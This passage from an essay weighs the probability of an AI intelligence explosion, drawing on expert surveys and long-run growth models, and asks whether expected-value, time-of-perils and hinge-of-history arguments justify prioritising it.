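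The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on. This may lower the estimates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed twenty-five researchers, twenty of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but their careers and often their shares depend on AI progress, so it isn't obvious that their answers deserve more weight.

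Some researchers think that recursive self-improvement has already begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 26 per cent said that AI systems could already improve themselves recursively, another 21 per cent expected this within two years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen. Only 6 per cent thought that superintelligence already existed, so at least a fifth of the sample believed that AI could already improve itself recursively but did not think it had reached superintelligence. The sample is too small to support many further conclusions.

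### Why a date is not a probability

Most published forecasts give a date for human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In the first results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly.

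A forecast date for AGI depends heavily on the definition and on any conditions attached to the question. Suppose a panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms most professionals in every non-physical occupation. The panel might give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050.

The panel's answers imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), not the even chance that a reader who overlooks the assumption might infer. Some surveys also ask experts to predict what other experts will later conclude, which may differ from their own beliefs about AI. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel after a reader found an error in how it handled a question of this kind.

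Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we still wouldn't know how likely an explosion is. AGI could arrive in 2030 and then improve slowly, because experiments held up research or the remaining problems were too hard. An explosion could also come before AGI, if AGI is defined as covering every occupation. AI systems that did nearly all AI research might start one even if they were mediocre lawyers and accountants, and the explosion would then bring AGI forward. Some people give early dates for AGI because they expect this, so treating their dates as separate evidence for an explosion would be double counting.

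The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are only loosely connected to their confidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers as a group gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median credence in the argument for an explosion didn't change.

Economists also don't assume that advanced AI would cause explosive growth. *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even in a scenario where AI progressed rapidly to something like AGI by 2030, only the people from the AI industry expected economic growth of more than 4 per cent a year. This is evidence against an early explosion in the whole economy, but weaker evidence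 against one confined to AI research, because broad capabilities could lag behind narrow ones.

### The record of past forecasts

The first predictions of a singularity were far too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

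Recent forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier. In the four AI Impacts surveys, the date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, put the first general AI system in 2062. That forecast has since moved earlier by decades. A forecaster who used all the available evidence would be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a series of large moves in one direction suggests that forecasters were learning too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several benchmarks.

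The bias isn't uniform, however. By 2022 and 2023, researchers had moved their forecasts later for fifteen of the eighteen specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016. Professional forecasters who predict an intelligence explosion also revise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

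The wording of a question can affect expert forecasts more than years of news. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* by 2042, but every *occupation* only by 2098. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, although the questions did differ in other ways. In 2023, researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put high-level machine intelligence seventeen years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it thirty-four years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that optimists about the field are more likely to take part.

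These problems arise in forecasts of dates, on which researchers get at least some feedback as AI reaches milestones. They have had no such feedback on forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The surveys therefore make a probability near zero or one hard to defend, but they don't give grounds for choosing between 15 per cent and 60 per cent.

### Fitting curves to the past

Another approach extrapolates the long-run growth of the human population or the economy. The 1960 population model behind Thorstad's comparison came from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026). On such a curve, the population doubles each time the time left before that date halves, so it should have doubled between 1826 and 1926, again by 1976,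 and again by 2001. The first two doublings happened roughly on schedule, from about one billion people to two billion and then four. But there were about six billion people in 2001, instead of eight, and a little over eight billion on the date the model gave for infinity.

The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason for the curve in 1993. His simplest model has two assumptions. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. And for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, so population rose in line with technology. Together these give:

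dP/dt = g · P²

Here P is the population and g is a constant. A population twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Bostrom arrived at the same equation for machine intelligence. In Jones's notation, Kremer's simplest model has λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers don't duplicate each other's work and ideas don't get harder to find.

Kremer compared the equation with population estimates going back a million years. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size. He also had a test that didn't depend on the curve. Rising seas after the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. By the time European ships arrived, the larger regions had developed better technology, as expected if more people produce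 more inventions.

The loop stopped in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restart it, since better algorithms would make more AI researchers possible, much as better farming once supported more people. Kremer's model is more relevant to AI than most growth curves because it describes a mechanism that could return. But it supports an explosion only if AI researchers add to progress as reliably as people did, and the evidence on β suggests that ideas get harder to find.

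David Roodman updated this work in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of the value of world output since 10,000 BCE and added randomness to the equation, so that a run of good or bad luck could change the economy's path for a long time. His fitted model gave a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047, which he didn't treat as a prediction. He took the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods and could explode or collapse.

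The world economy isn't on course for a singularity in 2047. On a simple hyperbola that reached infinity that year, output would grow by about 5 per cent in 2026, 10 per cent in 2037 and 20 per cent in 2042. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, and growth has slowed since the 1960s. A defender of the curve can reply that output has fallen behind it before and caught up. But if the curve allows for delays of decades, it is of little use for forecasting growth this century.

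The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the same history into three periods, each with its own steady growth rate. World output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialised. Growth thus sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry. If a fourth period brought a similar jump, output would double every three weeks to three months.

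Hanson's method extrapolates from only two jumps, and he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century. The method also doesn't identify a cause, so AI or some other technology could start the next mode. A mode with steady growth would have no singularity in Good's sense or von Foerster's.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data can't support the smooth curve. Hardly anyone counted people before modern times, so the population figures for most of the past ten thousand years are little better than guesses. Some scholars produced their figures by assuming a growth rate and working backwards. A curve fitted to such figures partly reflects those assumptions.

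He also pointed out that a few separate transitions would fit the data about as well. Under Kremer's equation, the growth rate should have risen steadily during the farming era as the population grew, whereas with separate transitions it should have stayed roughly level between the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The estimates for those millennia are too poor to show which happened.

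Garfinkel's objection greatly weakens the argument from the curve. If the acceleration came from two events with separate causes, there is no general law of accelerating growth to extrapolate. The objection doesn't count against an explosion with other causes, since AI might be a third such event, but that claim needs evidence about AI rather than the curve.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

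The probability also depends on which past cases resemble automated AI research. Diminishing returns are normal across technologies. A 2020 study that Fisher and Severini cite estimated that research productivity in the United States halves about every thirteen years, and found similar declines in fields as different as farming and cancer research. If AI research is like other fields, a long acceleration without ever-growing inputs would be an exception to almost everything on record, and Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence would be reasonable.

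AI research differs from farming and drug development because its products could help with the next round of research. The closest historical comparison may be the human population in Kremer's model, where more people produced more inventions, which in turn supported more people. Growth normally accelerated for as long as this feedback continued. However, very few historical cases are like this, and the main one stopped accelerating.

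People who agree on which past events are relevant can still get very different answers, depending on whether they measure time in years or by economic growth. If the relevant events are the beginnings of farming and industry, two transitions in roughly ten thousand years suggest about a 2 per cent chance of another in any given century. Hanson measures time by growth. In his account, output grew a few hundredfold, or by about eight doublings, in each earlier growth mode. Eight doublings at the industrial rate take about 120 years, so a new mode would be due any time now. We can't tell from history which measure to use.

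The comparison with earlier technologies still gives a reason to start with a fairly low credence in a long intelligence explosion and to raise it only on evidence that the returns to AI research are unusually high. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a burst lasting a year or two, which could happen even with diminishing returns.

### A dispute about how to read history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements of this kind largely explain the divide between "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and their opponents, the "skeptics". They claim that the two camps differ less over technical facts than over how technology develops in the long run. They describe three possible worlds. In the first, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations and progress stagnates. In the second, the two keep pace with each other. In the third, innovations outpace bottlenecks and growth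 snowballs, as in an intelligence explosion.

Fisher and Severini's best example is a long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book. Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off. It is hard to tell from past data who is right, since the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, it was around 92 per cent and still rising.

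In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's kind of extrapolation and relied partly on expert surveys, including one he ran with Müller. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had taken their expectations from Kurzweil and Vinge. The survey with Müller had a response rate of 31 per cent, and about two-thirds of its respondents came from conferences that the people running it had organised.

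This is a fair criticism of that survey, but it applies less to the later ones. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in mainstream venues and still found that they gave an intelligence explosion a substantial probability. Fisher and Severini also quote a 2007 observation that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil, and the AAAI panel was sceptical two years later. If researchers were merely repeating singularity enthusiasts, it is hard to see why their views changed mainly as AI improved.

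Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of argument, since they must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows a fairly constant process over long periods, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Kurzweil's argument depends on all three claims. Good's depends only on the first, because AI systems could start to improve themselves even if no other technology were accelerating.

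They also say that scientific proof can't settle the questions dividing the camps. That is true of Kurzweil's claims about the whole of history, but too pessimistic about an intelligence explosion. There, the third question narrows to whether the effort that AI adds to AI research grows faster than the problems get harder. Cunningham and his co-authors have roughly estimated this. Their inputs are poor, but better records from AI companies could improve them, whereas we won't find census data from 5000 BCE.

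## Can high stakes justify priority when the probability is low?

Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely may still have good reason to work on it. If enough depends on how an explosion goes, a small chance of improving the outcome could be worth more than a large chance of doing ordinary good.

This argument justifies taking a credence of a few per cent seriously. Some of its defenders go further and claim that such work is worth vastly more than almost anything else. That claim holds only if the future will be very long and we can influence it now, and there is little evidence for either.

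### The expected-value argument

Chalmers gives the simplest form of the argument. An intelligence explosion might bring cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or it might bring an arms race between machines and the end of the human race. He argues that even a small chance of an explosion makes it worth thinking about what forms it could take and whether people can influence the result, but he doesn't claim that the subject should take priority over all others.

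The estimates in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) suggest a bolder claim. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If computers around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay in settling it would then prevent about 10^38 lives. Even with only ten billion biological people around each star, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

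Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. People could probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades, which is little compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. An existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, would lose the whole future. He estimated that cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

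Bostrom gave a different answer for utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will come to exist. On their view, nobody loses anything when a possible person is never born. But people now alive might gain enormously if a singularity or a breakthrough in life extension let them live to see space settled. Bostrom thought technological forecasts were too unreliable to justify putting the chance of such breakthroughs below about 1 per cent. For these utilitarians, speed matters as well as safety, because people now alive may die of old age before a breakthrough comes. So high stakes alone don't settle whether to speed up or delay an intelligence explosion.

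Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their benchmark is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For superintelligence, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. This would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. The benefit depends on how many people will live in the future, so the table shows the lives gained per $100 on each of their three estimates.

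| Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

On the lowest estimate, only work on AI beats the nets, and it also has an ethical advantage over the other two. Many people deny that the absence of happy future people is a loss, so they may see little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the unborn. But a superintelligence with bad goals, or one that served a dictator, might rule over an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasted, and almost everyone would agree that those people's lives could go better or worse.

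To turn this into a case for giving an intelligence explosion priority, someone has to accept four premises:

1. The probability of an explosion is not negligible.
2. The stakes are vast.
3. Present effort can change the outcome for the better.
4. People should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The surveys and the estimates of the self-improvement loop are enough to support the first premise. Even Thorstad concludes only that the singularity hypothesis deserves low credence. The other three premises are harder to defend.

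### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad's 2023 paper *High risk, low reward* challenges the premise about stakes. Many people who call existential risk overwhelmingly important also think the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile.

He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. The risk of extinction in each century is also constant, at r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

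v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival secures this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r, so the gain is:

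f·r × v/r = f·v

The level of risk cancels out, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also means a shorter expected future. If the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by one hundredth raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, and survival secures the value of five centuries, so the gain is 0.01v. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.02 points, but survival secures fifty centuries, so the gain is still 0.01v.

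A gain of 0.01v is substantial, equivalent to about 100 million lives if ten billion people live in a century. But it is far below Bostrom's numbers, and the gain can't exceed v even if someone removes this century's risk entirely.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps less than one might expect. If the second century from now is worth four times as much as the first, the third nine times as much, and so on, then with a risk of 20 per cent per century, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v. With a risk of only 0.2 per cent, the same fractional cut would be worth 49,950v. Assuming that people today could make every future century safer doesn't help much either. If every century is worth v and the risk is a constant 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries gains five-ninths of v. The main obstacle is that humanity is unlikely to last long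 enough to benefit from these efforts.

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. The future after this century is then worth v × 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999v, and surviving this century secures 10,000v in total. Cutting the present risk by one hundredth still raises the chance of survival by 0.002, so the gain is:

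0.002 × 10,000v = 20v

This is 2,000 times the gain with constant risk. Thorstad calls the assumption behind it the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. It has to be a strong version of the hypothesis, because the danger must end soon and the safety that follows must be nearly complete. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the future after it is worth S, Thorstad's formula for the gain is:

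f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·S

The first term, the value gained during the dangerous period, is always less than v. The second, the value of a better chance of reaching safety, shrinks quickly as N grows because humanity must also survive all the other dangerous centuries. The table applies the formula to a cut of one hundredth in a present risk of 20 per cent.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
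|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2v | 2v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 0.16v | 1.6v | 16v |
| 10 centuries | 0.04v | 0.28v | 2.7v |
| 50 centuries | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |

Thorstad compares this with two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

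Ord's model also shows how optimistic the longtermist estimates are. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, 10^14 future lives, corresponds to 10,000 centuries of ten billion people each. Expecting that many centuries requires a risk of about 0.01 per cent per century. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, survival secures an expected five centuries, or 50 billion lives, and the value of $100 spent on AI safety falls from 100 lives to 0.05.

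Yet 0.05 lives is twice what the nets achieve. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about what $1 billion can do, work on AI could be worth funding even without counting an astronomical number of future lives. Thorstad allows that some efforts against existential risk may be justified by their benefits to people alive today. But AI safety would then be one good cause among several, and halving the estimate of what the money can do would make it no more effective than the nets.

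### Could superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a time of perils too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by learning to act together. But a government that now protects 5 per cent of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect if the whole world united, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent. The example above, however, requires the risk to fall two-thousandfold.

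Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people against natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 for the next century, and a colony on Mars would be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence.

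Superintelligence might do better than any of these. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that it could put a single entity in control of civilisation, one able to manage existential risks. If this happened within decades of an intelligence explosion, the dangerous period would be short. The safety might also be lasting, since an AI ruler would not age, could copy itself, and could watch for anyone building a weapon. Thorstad mentions the argument but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

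That leaves a large gap in his case as it applies to singularity hypotheses. An intelligence explosion might be both this century's greatest danger and what makes later centuries safe, though this suggestion is speculative too. Several rival superintelligences could make the world more dangerous, with faster wars and new weapons. A single ruler powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also block any reform, so a safe future might be a bad one. The stakes could still be vast then, but they would depend on who or what was in control, and reducing extinction risk would not be enough.

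Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of his paper. Showing that it is probably false would not be enough to defeat an expected-value argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion this century, and a 10 per cent chance that an explosion would reduce later risk to 0.01 per cent. The safe future then has a 1 per cent chance. If cutting present risk by one hundredth gains 20v in that case and 0.01v otherwise, its expected value is about 0.21v. This is twenty-one times the value with constant risk, and nearly all of it comes from the outcome with a 1 per cent chance.

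*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. This is a reasonable warning against certainty, but it doesn't justify any particular probability, and the value of reducing existential risk is almost proportional to the probability chosen. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that correcting three common errors brings that value far below the leading estimates, perhaps low enough to threaten the case for reducing the risk.

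### Tiny probabilities and enormous prizes

Acting on a 1 per cent chance is ordinary prudence. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. But the fourth premise also applies to much smaller chances. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^24 lives has an expected value of a trillion lives. By that measure, it is far better than saving a million lives for certain, though it will almost certainly save nobody.

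Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it implies that, however good the certain option and however small the chance of winning, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

The philosopher Bradley Monton rejects fanaticism and thinks people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. This matches how most people behave, but it is hard to say where the threshold lies or what counts as a single risk. A one-in-a-thousand danger can be divided into a thousand one-in-a-million ways for things to go wrong, and someone who ignored each of them separately would ignore the whole danger.

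The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an argument built from small steps. A 99.9 per cent chance of saving vastly more than a million lives seems better than saving a million for certain. Reducing that chance by a further 0.1 per cent also seems worthwhile if the prize is again vastly larger. After about 27,600 such steps, the chance is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving the million for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to name a step at which a slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

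Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper reports a similar reply from them, that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences of its own. They are right that rejecting it has drawbacks, but so does accepting it, because the most extravagant scenario we can't quite rule out will then decide everything. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the largest scenario with any credence tends to determine the expected number of future lives. A 0.01 per cent credence in people filling the Milky Way alone adds at least 10^32 expected lives. Their middle estimate of 10^18 needs only a one-in-a-billion credence in people filling the solar system.

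Most people in the dispute over singularity hypotheses don't need to settle this question, because their credences in an explosion run from a few per cent to well over half, and no sensible threshold for ignoring low probabilities would exclude those. Even if we leave out remote scenarios about the galaxy and use the estimate of 10^14 lives, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to fall from 0.1 per cent to one in four million before the nets did as well. A person would need Wilkinson's argument to justify the work if their credence really was that low, but not if it was 2 per cent.

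An individual donor has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. But 100,000 such donations make up the billion, and if every donor ignored a chance that small, nobody would fund the work. Governments already spend money to guard against unlikely catastrophes. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on tracking asteroids, although a large one is extremely unlikely to hit the Earth this century.

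### Knowing what will help

The weakest premise is that present effort can improve the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill consider their 1 per cent figure conservative but acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how well AI safety spending works.

Beyond the missing data, nobody can foresee most of the long-run effects of anything they do, a problem Greaves examined in a 2016 paper on cluelessness. Even a trip to the shops affects when other people meet, and therefore which children are born, and these effects spread through later generations. In such cases the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad whether the shopper goes or stays at home, so they cancel out in expectation and the shopper can ignore them.

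Work on an intelligence explosion is different because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Safety research may make AI systems easier to control but also more useful, so that companies deploy them sooner. Warnings about an explosion may persuade governments to prepare for one, or to race each other to start one. These effects don't cancel out exactly, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

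Some philosophers think that a person in this position should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose someone thinks that spending $1 billion could do anything from cutting the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000 to raising it by one in 200,000. With 10^14 future lives, the expected effect of $100 then ranges from saving 100 lives to losing 50. With 10^24, it ranges from saving a trillion to losing half a trillion. A longer future makes both numbers bigger, so the size of the stakes doesn't help the person decide whether to spend the money here.

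Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities includes some on which the work does almost no good, though they are less sure of this than of the same claim about a single probability. Their reply is persuasive against someone who is sure that the good and bad effects are equal, but less so against someone who can't rule out that the bad effects are larger.

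Their historical example shows how that could happen. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of hastening the scientific revolution. More effort would have made things worse, because they misunderstood what would benefit the future.

Cluelessness is a problem for bed nets too. Saving children from malaria also affects population, politics and economic growth for centuries, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that people who care about all the effects of their actions may be unable to say that even a very effective charity is better than a mediocre one. Anyone who raises cluelessness against work on an intelligence explosion therefore has to explain why it doesn't count against everything else. They could reply that people should act on the effects they can foresee and set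 aside those they have no idea about. That would favour bed nets, but it would also favour any work on AI with clear benefits in the next few years.

Research into which efforts would help is easier to defend than the efforts themselves. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it could be valuable even if nobody yet knows a direct way to improve the far future, as long as governments or donors later act on the findings. They also suggest saving money until a good opportunity appears, but that would be little use if an intelligence explosion came before anyone spent it. Research can also backfire. A study of how AI speeds up one company's work could help other developers go faster, and this concern was one of Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence from METR's report.

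## Is the present an unusually influential time?

People who put a near-term intelligence explosion ahead of every other question usually also believe that people alive now have a rare degree of influence over the long-run future. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that this claim, as he defines it, is quite unlikely to be true.

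His argument is a good reason to doubt that this is the most influential century, but a near-term intelligence explosion could deserve priority even if another century is more influential.

### What counts as influence

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by using a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Investing includes saving money and spending time recruiting more people who want to do good impartially. He chose this definition because it bears on the practical decision of whether to use resources now or invest them. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future has a strong reason to save unless current opportunities are exceptionally good.

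On this definition, influence depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal moment without being influential. People facing an intelligence explosion today would also lack influence if they couldn't tell which actions would help.

MacAskill tests the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to have an astronomical number of people. He knows of two views that might support it. The time of perils view holds that the risk of extinction is high now and will soon fall. The value lock-in view holds that people will invent a technology that lets them, or their machines, fix the values that govern the rest of the future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence is the best-known example of value lock-in.

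### One century in a million

MacAskill sets his prior with the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason, before looking at the evidence, as if they were equally likely to be anyone in the history of their world. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a random resident has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its hundred funniest.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 online post that became the later paper, applies this reasoning to centuries. Civilisation might last a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. Even if the chance of that is only 0.01 per cent, we should expect at least a million centuries. Only one can be the most influential, so the prior probability that it is this one is one in a million.

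Evidence changes the odds through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 1 to 999,999, so the likelihood ratio must be about a million to make them even. MacAskill notes that a well-run randomised trial whose result just reaches the usual significance threshold has a ratio of about 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as decisive. Reaching a million would take thirteen independent such trials, all with the same result, or three independent pieces of decisive evidence.

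He thinks that the evidence for a hinge of history falls far short of this. When he wrote, it consisted of informal arguments about the future that few outside critics had examined. He also estimated the likelihood ratio more directly. If this were the most influential century, people would almost certainly see signs of it, but people in other centuries saw such signs too. The philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If just one of the past hundred centuries had offered equally convincing signs, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1 per cent and the likelihood ratio about 100. This would raise a prior of one in a million to only one in 10,000.

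MacAskill calls the 1 per cent figure conservative, and I agree. The rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars could all have looked decisive to people at the time. If ten of the hundred centuries had looked decisive without being so, the ratio would be only 10.

He also thinks people tend to overrate their own era. Present events are easier to notice than future ones, and people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, such as trains and bicycles. He and others who want more action against extinction also have a motive to see the present as dangerous. He compares the hinge claim to a pack of cards dealt in perfect order. Every order is equally unlikely in a shuffled pack, but a perfect one suggests that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, when people reason their way to the conclusion that they live at the most important time ever, an error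 in their reasoning is the more likely explanation.

In 2019, after allowing for several ways in which the present is unusual, MacAskill put his credence in the claim at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

### Should the prior favour early times?

In a comment on the 2019 post, Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but he thought the prior was wrong. Some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, can happen only once. If such an event had a 10 per cent chance of happening in each century that began without it, the chance that it happened in the first century would be 10 per cent, in the second 9 per cent and in the third 8.1 per cent. Earlier centuries are therefore more likely to be decisive, even if the risk is constant.

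Nobody knows the real chance per century, so Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. Ord thinks counting lives is better than counting centuries, because far more people are alive now than in most earlier periods. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which raises the chance to about one in 20. He prefers a variant of the rule that halves both chances.

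The table shows how much the choice of prior matters.

| Prior | Chance before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Chance after evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Uniform over the first tenth of them | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | About 2,000 | 5% |
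| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 19 | 84% |

The comparison is rough because Ord and MacAskill assign priors to different claims. Ord estimates the probability that a decisive event happens, while MacAskill estimates the probability that the present is the most influential time. MacAskill pointed out that a lock-in might come this century without anyone being able to affect it.

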